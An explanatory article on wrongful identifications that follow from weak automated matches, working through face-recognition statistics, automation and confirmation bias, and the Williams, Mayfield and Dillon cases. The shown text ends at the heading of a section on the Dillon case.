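# How people misidentify threats by acting on weak automated matches

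## What an automated match is, and how much it proves

An automated match is a computer system's report that something new resembles something on file. The new thing may be a face on a shop camera, a fingerprint from a crime scene, a number plate, a radar track or the address of a computer that has attacked a network. The system compares it with stored records, or with the description of a known type of threat, and reports any resemblance to an operator, who decides or helps decide what to do about it. Police officers, soldiers and analysts have sometimes treated a resemblance as an identification and arrested, shot or accused the wrong people as a result.

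The error can begin in the system, which may match two different people, or in the stored record, which may be out of date or carry the wrong name. The operator may check the match badly or not at all, and an organisation may pass on a tentative result as a firm one. Most of the examples below are face searches, because researchers have measured nearly every step of them.

### One search from start to finish

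In the first publicly reported case of its kind, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a false face match. He sued the city, and *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) uses the court papers to reconstruct the search.

A surveillance camera had filmed a thief, and police took three stills from the video. The image or trace used in a search is called the probe. The probe in this case had few pixels, and the analyst who handled it noted its poor quality, but the search went ahead. The gallery, the set of stored records that a probe is compared with, held about 49 million images, including current and expired Michigan driving licences, state identity cards and arrest photographs.

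Face recognition software reduces each face to a set of numbers, called a template, and calculates a similarity score from two templates (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, 2026). Different products use different scales. In the sample result in *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), an evaluation of 203 algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the top candidate has a score of 3.142, which is too high to be a probability. A score that looks like a percentage is easier to misread. The "93 percent" in the search that led to Robert Dillon's arrest measured the similarity between two photographed faces, not the probability that they belonged to the same man.

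Two recognition programs searched for the Detroit thief, and each returned a candidate list of the 243 most similar records, ranked by similarity. An expired licence photograph of Williams stood ninth on one list, and the other list did not include him. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list. The analyst compared the candidates with the probe, found "several features that were consistent", and chose Williams as the investigative lead, the name that goes to detectives. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) includes his case among nine wrongful arrests in which a witness then picked the wrong person from a photo lineup.

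### Searches that can return nothing, and searches that cannot

Each list would have had 243 names even if the thief had never been to Michigan, so being on a list did not mean that a person had passed a test of likeness.

Agencies can avoid this by setting a threshold, a score below which the system reports nothing. NIST describes high thresholds as normal where the volume of searches is large and staff are few, for example when checking whether a driving licence applicant already holds one under another name. Most of those searches should produce an empty list. For photographs from crime scenes, the usual threshold is effectively zero, so the system returns a preset number of nearest records and a person must always review them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return somebody anyway. NIST gives it as 100% for searches with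 a fixed list length, because they always return somebody. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) describes an intermediate practice as common in law enforcement, in which officers review everyone above a set level, however many that is.

An investigator usually cannot know whether the person on the video is in the gallery. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) points out that if he is not, every candidate is wrong. Laboratory accuracy figures often don't account for this. According to *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), most academic research assumes that the right person is in the gallery, but false arrests have followed from searches in which he was not.

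A high threshold reduces false matches, and with good photographs it still finds most people who have a record. NIST set thresholds so that one search in 100 for a person not in the database would return somebody. Eight leading algorithms then missed 0.4% to 2.8% of the people who did have a record when the probe was a mugshot, and 31% to 38% when it was an uncontrolled "wild" photograph. The software has improved a great deal since those 2018 results. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives miss rates of 0.10% to 0.15% for several leading products at a setting ten times stricter, though the two editions of the test are not strictly comparable. Poor images remain a problem. Pangelinan and colleagues fixed a threshold on good images and then blurred or shrank the probes. As quality fell, the method recognised fewer than 2% of the people with a record as having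 one. It hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it hardly ever found anyone either, which helps to explain why investigators with a grainy still prefer a search that always returns a list of names.

### Why a larger gallery contains closer lookalikes

Suppose that one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the thief to fool a careful observer. A gallery of 500 strangers has about a 0.5% chance of containing such a person, and a gallery of 24,000 has about a 21% chance. A gallery of 49 million would contain roughly 490 of them. The software is the same in each case, but it picks the best resemblance from a larger crowd. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) notes that the top wrong score in a search is a maximum over the whole gallery, so it tends to be well above the score of an ordinary pair of strangers.

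Argueta and colleagues used police booking photographs to measure how gallery size affects the similarity of the top match. They searched for each man in galleries that excluded his own pictures, so the top result was always a lookalike. On a scale where identical templates score 1, the lookalike's average similarity was 0.181 in a gallery of 500 images, 0.249 in one of 5,000 and 0.406 in one of about 24,000. They used only eight men, and only the difference between the smallest and largest galleries is statistically reliable. They add that the number of records from the demographic group of the person being searched for matters most. Doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men harder but has little effect on searches for women.

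Relatives are an extreme case. NIST found that comparisons between identical twins often scored above even a strict threshold, and estimated that its collection of 12.3 million people included hundreds of thousands of twins.

### How often a candidate is the right person

In this example, a gallery holds 10 million records, and the threshold is set so that one in a million comparisons between records of different people produces a reported match, called a false match. The culprit has an even chance of having a record in the gallery, and if he does, the search has a 95% chance of finding it.

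The search makes 10 million comparisons, so it produces about 10 false candidates (10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000) and, on average, 0.475 true ones (0.5 × 0.95). Over a thousand such searches, police would receive about 10,000 wrong names and 475 right ones, and an officer who picked one of these names at random would be right 4.5% of the time. "One in a million" is the error rate of a single comparison, but it is easy to mistake it for the chance that this particular man is innocent, which makes the match sound nearly certain.

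The rate in the example is illustrative, but not unrealistic. Edakoth and colleagues say that modern systems miss fewer than 1% of true matches at false positive rates below one in a million, on the kind of images governments normally use. Judging from NIST's figures, one leading algorithm makes closer to one false match in 10 billion comparisons when the mugshots are good.

The order of the list helps officers choose, because the culprit's record, if there is one, usually scores higher than any stranger's. In NIST's searches of 12 million people with good photographs, the best algorithm failed to put the right person first in only 0.12% of searches. If the culprit's record always came first whenever the search found it, the first name on the list would be right in 47.5% of searches, ten times as often as a random pick. In the other 52.5%, the first name would belong to a lookalike, either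 because the culprit is not in the gallery (50%) or because the search missed him (2.5%).

Raising the threshold can push the figure past 50%, but better ranking alone cannot, because some stranger will almost always clear the current threshold. At a threshold that allows one false match in 10 billion comparisons, the same gallery would yield a false candidate only once in a thousand searches, and nearly every name returned would be correct. But the culprit's own record has to clear the higher threshold too, and it may well not if the search uses a poor still from a surveillance camera.

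### Live alerts and the base rate

Some systems compare everyone who walks past a camera with a list of wanted people and alert nearby officers when a score passes the threshold. How likely an alert is to be correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of passers-by who are wanted.

Suppose 100,000 people pass in a day, 5 of them are on the list, and the system detects 90% of those 5 and gives one false alert per 10,000 people. It would produce 4.5 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so an officer who stopped someone at every alert would have the wrong person about 69% of the time. The police force could still truthfully announce that its system is wrong about only one passer-by in 10,000.

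If the same crowd contained 50 wanted people, 82% of alerts would be right, but only 8% would be right if it contained one. The software performs identically in all three cases, so an officer cannot judge how much to trust an alert from the manufacturer's accuracy figure alone.

### What further evidence adds

Odds make it easier to see how evidence accumulates. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 31% is 0.45 to 1. The rule for new evidence is:

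odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if this is the right person, divided by the probability of seeing it if he is not. A live alert has a 90% chance of occurring for a wanted person and a 0.01% chance for anyone else, so its ratio is 9,000, which is very strong evidence. But the odds that a random passer-by is wanted start at 5 to 99,995. Multiplying them by 9,000 gives 0.45 to 1, which is the same 31% probability as before.

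The first-ranked candidate from the earlier example has a 47.5% probability of being the culprit, or odds of about 0.9 to 1. Suppose detectives obtain his phone records and find that the phone was beside the shop at the time of the theft, and that they would find this for 80% of culprits and 1% of innocent people. The finding is then 80 times as likely if he is the culprit, which raises the odds to about 72 to 1 and the probability to 98.6%. The phone records are independent corroboration, meaning evidence that supports the identification and that the match neither produced nor influenced. The 1% is an assumption, and it would be far too low for a man who works next door.

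A photo lineup corroborates a match less than it seems to, because the search selected the candidate for his resemblance to the person in the probe, and the witness is then judging whether he resembles the person she saw. The relevant comparison is with the innocent people such a search would put forward, who also resemble the person in the probe. A witness is much more likely to pick one of them than to pick an ordinary stranger, which raises the denominator of the ratio and so lowers the ratio.

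Argueta and colleagues' experiment gives a rough estimate of how much. They had 104 students learn a man's face by sorting photographs of him, then showed each student a lineup of six pictures, one at a time. When the man was in the lineup, students picked him 54.9% of the time. When the top lookalike from the 500-image gallery replaced him, they picked the lookalike 8.2% of the time. With the top lookalike from the 24,000-image gallery, the figure was 20.2%. Students therefore picked the man 6.7 times as often as the first lookalike and 2.7 times as often as the second.

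| New evidence | Likelihood ratio | A candidate at 4.5% rises to | A candidate at 47.5% rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone record (assumed figures) | 80 | 79% | 99% |
| Witness picks him; lookalikes from 500 images | 6.7 | 24% | 86% |
| Witness picks him; lookalikes from 24,000 images | 2.7 | 11% | 71% |
| Anything equally likely for a lookalike | 1 | 4.5% | 47.5% |

These ratios are approximate because the lineups with the true man and those with the closest lookalikes used partly different faces, and because the participants were students who had just studied a face, not witnesses to a robbery. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, though, and real galleries are hundreds or thousands of times larger. If the lookalikes were so similar that witnesses picked them as often as the culprit, a positive lineup would add no evidence against the suspect.

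An analyst's remark that the features are consistent has the same problem, since consistent features are what put the candidate on the list. Running a second algorithm is a better check than it might seem, but it is not fully independent. Pangelinan and colleagues sent each probe to ten separately trained copies of one matching algorithm, expecting the copies to agree on a true match and pick different strangers when the person was not in the gallery. That is mostly what happened. With good images in a gallery of about 13,000 people, all ten put the same person first for 99.9% of those who had a record. They also all agreed on one person, necessarily the wrong one, for about 6% of those who had none. Unanimity was therefore about 17 times as likely when the person was in the gallery as when they were not, which is useful evidence but far weaker than ten independent confirmations would be.

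### Automation bias and confirmation bias

The arithmetic describes what a match is worth to someone who weighs it correctly. Psychologists have found two habits that get in the way.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it or when nobody has checked. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka divided the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which people follow the machine's advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence. She had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. She told them that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. The aid made six recommendations that the gauges or the map contradicted,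 and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. It also failed to announce six real events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without one.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so overconfidence in it does not explain their mistakes. They guessed that its recommendations were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. The aid also helped overall. Across all 100 events, students who had it responded correctly to about 89 and the others to about 84. A system can raise average performance and still cause a particular kind of mistake, which in police work may be a wrongful arrest.

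The order of real candidate lists also affects professionals' judgments. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

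Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. It can affect comparisons made without a machine. In an older experiment that Stewart and Kukucka summarise, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Stewart and Kukucka say such outside information has the most influence when the comparison is difficult or ambiguous. Comparisons involving a blurred face from a surveillance camera are usually both.

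Automation bias can therefore make someone a suspect, and confirmation bias can then keep investigators from ruling him out. An operator accepts the name at the top of a list without much checking, then counts shared features as support and attributes differences to bad lighting or an old photograph. A colleague who hears the name before looking at the images also starts out believing the match is right, as does a detective who asks whether the suspect could have been near the shop but not whether he was somewhere else. The case file begins to look like a series of separate confirmations, when much of it is based on one similarity score. Merino and colleagues knew of at least seven wrongful arrests when they wrote, and in these cases police had often failed to check alibis or collect key evidence.

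The search for the Detroit thief fits this pattern but doesn't quite prove it. The analyst had a poor probe image. Williams ranked ninth on one candidate list, which didn't include his current photograph, and he wasn't on the second list. The analyst still reported the features that agreed. It was reasonable to prefer the list that contained Williams, because its algorithm dated from about 2018 and the other's from 2011. But the use of a newer algorithm wasn't evidence that Williams was the thief, and an alibi check could have tested that without relying on his face.

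## The FBI's fingerprint identification of Brandon Mayfield, 2004

In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, because its laboratory had matched his left index finger to a print on a bag of detonators in Spain. Three FBI examiners and an outside expert picked by Mayfield's own lawyers all wrongly identified the print as his.

We can learn more about how operators reason from this case than from the Detroit face search, because Spanish police later found the man who had left the print. Investigators could then check each feature the examiners claimed to see against his fingerprint. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, uses this method and also draws on interviews with about 70 people.

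### From a bag in Madrid to a name in Oregon

On 11 March 2004, bombs on several commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people and injured more than 1,400. Police found a blue plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations. The bag had many fingerprints on it, but the Spanish National Police thought only two were clear enough to use, and numbered them 17 and 20. Two days after the attack, Interpol forwarded images of 14 prints from the investigation to the FBI.

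Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI Laboratory's fingerprint units, prepared print 17 for a database search by marking points, or minutiae, which are places where a ridge ends or splits in two. A complete print has 75 to 175 of them, according to *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues*, a chapter of the review. A crime-scene print often shows only a fraction of the finger, and if it was left on a plastic bag, folds or wrinkles in the bag can distort it.

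The FBI's gallery held more than 470 million prints from 47 million people. The search program compared the position and direction of the marked points, and the number of ridges between them, with those in the stored prints. It did not compare the path a ridge takes from one point to the next or distinguish a ridge that ends from one that splits. It returned up to 20 candidates for each database.

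Mayfield was fourth on the list of 20 from the criminal file, which held his prints because police had arrested him as a teenager over a car burglary. The charge was later dismissed. The man who had left the print was not in the database searched, so every candidate was wrong.

Mayfield's rank gave a mild reason for caution. In earlier searches that led to an identification, the person identified had the highest score more than 80% of the time and one of the top three more than 90% of the time. But the laboratory did not require examiners to consider rank or score, and they decided entirely by their own comparison. Green compared the images and concluded that Mayfield had left print 17. He then stopped without finishing the list, which was normal practice. At that stage, he knew only the candidate's FBI number and which finger the candidate's print came from.

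### The checks inside the laboratory

Green's unit chief, Michael Wieners, had glanced at the two prints on the screen while Green was still working and said the comparison looked good. He chose John Massey to do the formal verification. Massey was a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, working on contract. He knew that a colleague had already made an identification, as verifiers at the laboratory normally did, and he confirmed it on 19 March.

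Wieners then discussed the comparison with both men. The upper left part of print 17 contained clear details that did not match Mayfield's fingerprint, and Wieners later said this area gave him "heartburn from the get-go". He nevertheless accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch, although he had not yet done a full examination of his own.

Two other examiners looked at the prints informally, and both noticed differences as well as similarities. One decided the comparison was too difficult to complete in the time he had. The other did not believe the upper left part was a separate touch, and thought he might have mentioned some concerns to Green in passing. Neither was an official verifier, and the identification went ahead. Another unit chief carried out what the laboratory called a peer review, but it covered the paperwork and could have covered little else, because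 Green's report did not describe the features behind his conclusion and the rules did not require it to.

Several experienced people had approved the result, but only Green and Massey had formally examined the prints, and Massey left no record of his reasoning.

### An investigation built on the match

The FBI began watching Mayfield around the clock on 19 March and later secretly searched his home and office. It learned that he was a Muslim, that his wife came from Egypt, that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, and that he had contacts with suspected terrorists. It found nothing tying him to the Madrid bombings. He and his wife had expired passports, and there was no record of a trip to Spain.

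That absence of evidence should have lowered confidence in the match. A man who had handled a bag of detonators in Madrid would probably have left some trace of the journey, so a thorough search was more likely to find nothing if Mayfield was innocent. Investigators instead looked for explanations that would preserve the match. One of the lead agents remarked that if Mayfield was guilty, he was "one cool customer". Investigators also considered whether he had travelled under another name, or had touched the bag in the United States before someone took it to Spain.

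The same reasoning appeared in the sworn statement the FBI used to obtain Mayfield's arrest. An agent stated that Mayfield might have travelled under a false name, because there was no record of travel under his own, and argued that he might use false documents to flee. The Inspector General called the inference about false documents unfounded. The officials whom investigators questioned could point to no evidence, apart from the fingerprint, that had supported the wording when they first drafted it.

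A thorough enough search of an innocent man's life will also turn up things that look suspicious only because of the match. After Mayfield's arrest, agents opened a safe deposit box and found $10,000 in hundred-dollar bills, which turned out to be his wife's inheritance. They also found that someone had used the family's computers to visit websites about Spanish railways and Spain's largest airline.

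### How a disagreement became an agreement

On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison of Mayfield's prints was negative. Green and Wieners re-examined the prints and kept to their conclusion. By 15 April the FBI's counterterrorism staff were reporting that the laboratory was "absolutely confident", although the laboratory had not learned why the Spanish disagreed or given the prints to an examiner who had no stake in the answer.

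Wieners flew to Madrid and met about ten Spanish officials on 21 April. According to the Americans present, a Spanish examiner said that his colleagues had found eight points in agreement but also several differences, including in the upper left part of the print and in the shape of the ridges near the finger joint. Wieners offered an explanation for each difference and left expecting the Spanish to agree. Two Spanish officials later told investigators that his presentation had impressed them, but that nobody on their side had agreed with it and they had only promised to look again.

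The FBI's representative in Madrid wrote in a memorandum that all the Spanish staff "seemed satisfied" with the identification. An agent in Portland relied on the memorandum when he drafted the statement for the court. An earlier draft had described the negative report explicitly, but the representative objected because Spanish contacts had supplied the report in confidence. The final version said that the preliminary Spanish findings were not consistent with the FBI's, that the Spanish were believed to have "felt satisfied" after the meeting, and that they would continue their analysis.

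Judge Robert Jones took this to mean that the dispute was over. On 17 May, when Mayfield's lawyers raised press reports of Spanish doubts, he replied that the Spanish had consulted the FBI and "agreed with the 100 percent identification". This mistake came from three rounds of summary, each a little firmer or vaguer than the one before, and not from the search program or anyone comparing fingerprints.

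### Arrest and release

After journalists began asking about an American suspect on 4 May, the FBI feared Mayfield would flee or destroy evidence. It arrested him on 6 May as a material witness. American law lets a judge detain a material witness, someone whose testimony matters to a criminal case, if a summons might not secure that testimony. Officials involved in the case said they did not have enough evidence to charge him with a crime. Mayfield told the court that the print was not his, and that if it was, he did not know how it got there. For the first six days, his jailers kept him in his cell for up to 22 hours a day.

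The judge agreed to an independent examination. Mayfield's lawyers chose Kenneth Moses, a former San Francisco police examiner, from three names that the FBI Laboratory had recommended. On 19 May Moses testified that the comparison was "quite difficult" but that 16 points corresponded and the print was Mayfield's.

That same day the Spanish police told the FBI that print 17 came from the right middle finger of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, and print 20 from his right thumb. They had found documents with his name in the ruins of a flat where suspects blew themselves up in April, and they had his fingerprints on file from an immigration case. Daoud's finger matched the upper left part of print 17, which the FBI had attributed to a separate touch. Wieners said his heart sank when he saw it.

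Mayfield went home on 20 May, after 14 days in custody, although the prosecutor told the court that the government still believed the print was his. Some of the laboratory's examiners now favoured Daoud, some still favoured Mayfield, and others thought that each man had left part of the print. On 24 May the laboratory withdrew its identification, saying the print was of no value for identifying anyone, and the FBI apologised. It did not issue a report naming Daoud until 16 July.

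### Why the examiners saw Mayfield's finger

The two men's fingerprints were unusually alike. Shortly after the identification, Green charted 15 points on which print 17 and Mayfield's print agreed, and other FBI examiners later used 10 of those points in print 17 to identify Daoud. Those 10 points were real features that lay in similar places on both men's fingers, faced in similar directions, and had consistent numbers of ridges between them. The Inspector General knew of no systematic study of how rare this is, but published examples of similar prints from different fingers had at most eight or nine matching points. Searching hundreds of millions of prints also makes finding a rare resemblance much more likely, for the reasons given in the previous section.

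The two men's fingerprints were not identical, however. In several places a ridge ended on one man's finger and split on the other's. Print 17 was often too unclear to show whether the ridge ended or split, and the examiners gave too little weight to this when they counted the points in agreement. A rule requiring a minimum number of points would not necessarily have prevented the error, because many supporters of such rules favour a minimum of 12, and the examiners believed they had at least 15.

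Some of the other points came from what the Inspector General called circular reasoning. Once the examiners had found as many as ten real similarities, they began using Mayfield's clear print to interpret the blurred one. They read an ambiguous mark in print 17 as a ridge ending because Mayfield had a ridge ending there, although Daoud's finger had no such feature.

The extra points, which raised the count from 10 to 15, added almost nothing to the evidence. An examiner who finds a point only because the suspect's print has one in that place would have found a different point for a different suspect, so the point's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

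The database search happened to preserve a partial record of what Green saw before he knew of any candidate. He had marked several points for the computer to search, so investigators could compare those markings with his later reading of the same points and with Daoud's fingerprint.

The examiners also relied on details much smaller than ridge endings, such as pores, the outline of a ridge's edge, and tiny dots between ridges. These can look different in two prints from the same finger, and fingerprint specialists disagree about how far to trust them. None of the tiny details the FBI had matched to Mayfield corresponded to anything in Daoud's prints. Some appeared in only one of the FBI's several sets of Mayfield's prints, which suggested they were accidents of inking or pressure. The examiners discounted other tiny details that did not fit Mayfield.

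The examiners also explained away differences between the prints. Under the FBI's "one discrepancy rule", a single difference between two prints rules out an identification unless the examiner has a valid explanation for it. Since the laboratory claimed complete certainty for its identifications, it needed to be just as certain of its explanations. The examiners attributed the differences in the upper left part of the print to a second touch, but this was far from certain, because the ridges continued smoothly across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides.

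The Inspector General found each explanation for the other differences plausible on its own but thought there were too many of them. The identification could be correct only if every explanation was right. If there were five differences, and each explanation had an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be only about 33% (0.8⁵).

The last cause the Inspector General listed was that the laboratory failed to re-examine the print properly after the Spanish report of 13 April. The laboratory was overconfident in its examiners, so it did not treat the disagreement as a warning.

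### Did the second examiner's knowledge matter?

An international panel of fingerprint experts that the FBI convened in June 2004 thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted the later examinations. The Inspector General, however, found no compelling evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. Massey had declined an interview, so nobody could reconstruct his reasoning, and Moses had reached the same wrong answer even though he was under no pressure to support an FBI colleague.

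The argument from Moses is weaker than it looks because he knew what the FBI had concluded, even though he may not have felt any loyalty to Green. He later explained that after finding eight matching points, more than he had ever seen in prints from two different people, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His mistake could have come from the similarity of the prints, from knowing the FBI's conclusion, or from both. Distinguishing these causes would have required an examiner who did not know that conclusion.

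The panel and the Inspector General also disagreed about automation bias. Several panel members blamed excessive faith in the database. The Inspector General rejected this because Green had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without identifying anyone, and because the system had given him a list of candidates rather than a single name. The evidence for confirmation bias is much stronger. The system listed Mayfield as a candidate, but the examiners supplied the extra points and the explanations themselves.

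### What part his religion played

The examiners did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim when they identified him, and the records available to them did not show it. The FBI learned of his religion after the laboratory had verified the match and the field investigation had begun. The Inspector General therefore concluded that his religion played no part in the original identification or in the decision to open a full investigation.

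By the time of the Spanish report, the examiners knew about Mayfield's religion, his work for a convicted terrorist, and his contacts. One of them admitted that if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American television advertising, the laboratory might have re-examined it more sceptically and caught its mistake. The Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's religion was not the sole or primary reason the laboratory failed to reconsider the match, but that it had probably contributed, along with the other facts agents had gathered about him.

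The Inspector General found that the fingerprint had largely driven the field agents' work and that knowledge of Mayfield's religion had not improperly influenced it. A federal prosecutor in Portland did describe his beliefs as a "mildly corroborating factor". The FBI expected the bombers to be Muslims, but Mayfield's religion was poor corroboration because a great many Muslims had nothing to do with the Madrid bombings, and the FBI was examining him only because of the fingerprint match.

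### Testing examiners with their own past decisions

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron used the publicity around Mayfield to test how often expectation changes an examiner's mind. They recruited five experienced examiners who had never seen the Mayfield prints and had agreed to be tested at some unspecified time. For each, they retrieved a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in real casework about five years earlier.

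A colleague then showed each examiner the old pair, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case, and asked for an opinion based only on the prints. One examiner again called it a match. Three said the prints came from different people, and another said there was not enough information to decide.

Some of these changes could be ordinary inconsistency. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Bradford Ulery, Austin Hicklin and colleagues had 72 examiners judge some of the same pairs again after about seven months, and the examiners repeated 89% of their identifications. If examiners abandon 11% of their identifications, at least four of five examiners would change their decisions by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The comparison is rough because harder pairs produce more changes, and five people are too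 few to estimate the size of the effect. Dror and his colleagues also used an extreme suggestion that pushed examiners away from a match, whereas the examiners in Mayfield's case had reason to expect one.

The shuffling experiment from the previous section was larger and dealt with the candidate list itself. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Kasey Wertheim and colleagues gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists, requiring 55,200 comparisons. Examiners were more likely to miss the true match in some positions than in others, and they sometimes chose a wrong print near the top when the right one was further down. Mayfield's place near the top of his list may have influenced the examiners in the same way, though nobody can now establish that.

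### The objection from low error rates

Defenders of fingerprint evidence can fairly say that examiners rarely identify the wrong person. An FBI unit chief testified in 2002 that the laboratory made about one wrong identification every 11 years. That figure counts only the errors that somebody noticed, but controlled tests also show low rates. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of the pairs from different people and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs from the same person.

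The 2011 researchers took their non-matching pairs from searches of the FBI's own database. Their result therefore withstands the usual objection that a test with ordinary pairs would understate the danger, since database searches select the hardest non-matches. Hicklin and colleagues repeated the test with candidates from the FBI's newer search system in *Accuracy and reproducibility of latent print decisions on comparisons from searches of an automated fingerprint identification system* (2025). Across 156 examiners and more than 14,000 responses, the rate of false identifications was 0.2%.

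Even so, the answer is persuasive when the prints are extremely similar. Jonathan Koehler and Shiquan Liu's *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches* (2021) reports a compulsory test of 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies that included two pairs of very similar prints from different people. On one pair, 17 of 107 agencies (15.9%) made a false identification, and on the other, 27 of 96 (28.1%) did.

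These results are compatible because most prints on a candidate list are not similar enough to fool a competent examiner. The average error rate therefore stays low, and errors are concentrated in the few close pairs. Koehler and Liu's test included only two such pairs and does not measure how often real searches produce them. The 0.1% and 0.2% figures come from volunteers who knew researchers were testing them and had not seen a colleague's conclusion.

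The rates also apply to each comparison separately. An examiner who compares a print with 20 wrong candidates has about a 2% chance of wrongly identifying someone if the error rate is 0.1%, and about a 4% chance if it is 0.2%. Thousands of searches in which the culprit is not on file would therefore produce a substantial number of false identifications for verification to catch.

Blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first's conclusion, should catch many false identifications. In the 2011 experiment, no two examiners made the same false identification, so an independent second opinion would have exposed every one. Blind verification will work less well on prints like Mayfield's, because the second examiner sees the same misleading resemblance as the first. If each of two examiners had a 28% chance of being deceived by a very similar pair of prints, both would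 be deceived about 8% of the time, even if neither knew the other's conclusion.

### What the FBI changed

The examiners had made their mistakes without breaking any explicit laboratory procedure, so the procedures had to change. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General made 18 recommendations in 2006. They covered research into objective criteria for an identification, more specific operating procedures, fuller records, verification, reviews of past cases, and written explanations of errors. Its *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) followed up on them.

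The reform most directly aimed at circular reasoning requires FBI examiners to complete and document their analysis of the crime-scene print before they look at any known print, an approach related to what forensic scientists call sequential unmasking. They trace the print ridge by ridge and decide whether it contains enough reliable detail to identify someone. The laboratory's unit chiefs had described analysing the unknown print first as good practice even before 2004, but the old procedures did not require a record showing whether an examiner had done so. The record now lets a supervisor distinguish the points an examiner found unaided from those he found only after seeing the suspect's print.

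The FBI also adopted written procedures for blind verification, which it revised in April 2011 as the follow-up review was ending. Under the old system, a verifier knew that a colleague had made an identification and could discuss the prints with that colleague. If the verifier disagreed, the supervisor could ask someone else to verify the identification, and no policy required the laboratory to record the disagreement in the case file.

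The Inspector General found significant progress on most of the recommendations. The laboratory had sometimes used a different method from the one recommended, or had put a change into its training materials instead of its operating procedures. In those cases it had still met the purpose of the recommendation. Several of the most important recommendations remained unfinished because they depended on ongoing research, including work on objective criteria for declaring a match. By then the criminal fingerprint file alone held the prints of more than 67 million people.

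## Arrests made from face recognition searches: Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps

The FBI's examiners compared Mayfield's fingerprints themselves, but in a face recognition case, the officer who requests an arrest may never see the candidate list and may know only what a colleague wrote about it. In August 2024, police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, a self-employed crab fisherman, after a colleague's message about a face recognition result led to a photo lineup. Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the crime and says he had never been to the town.

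Dillon sued in June 2026 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and most of what follows comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives one side of the case. Dillon's lawyers quote some evidence from police notes and the warrant application. They make other allegations "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they think are true but do not know firsthand.

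### From a phone photograph to a "93% match"

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She called her mother, and he left. An officer watched the security footage the next morning and attached two photographs from his phone to his report. Dillon's lawyers believe the officer had photographed the computer screen instead of copying the video, which would have added glare and lost detail. The man's face was already partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

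Scott O'Connell, who took over the investigation, searched booking photographs and the county sex offender register without finding a suspect. In late November he sent the pictures to neighbouring forces. Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied by email on 15 December. According to O'Connell's notes, Walters had submitted the pictures to a face recognition program, which "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

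The 93% was only a similarity score. The word "match" was also misleading, because a search like this produces candidates and Walters passed on only one name. Dillon's lawyers believe Walters did not mention how many other people the program had returned, how they had scored or how poor the pictures were, and did not warn that the result was only a lead. If they are right, O'Connell could not have known whether, for example, three other men had scored 92%.

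The program Walters used is less certain than press reports suggest. The ACLU's press release *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) identified it as the statewide system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. That system, the Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System (FACES), held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and Florida driving licence photographs. The ACLU of Florida's original complaint, *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), listed the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. The amended version, filed in July, dropped him and no longer specifies which database Walters searched.

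### Evidence that pointed elsewhere

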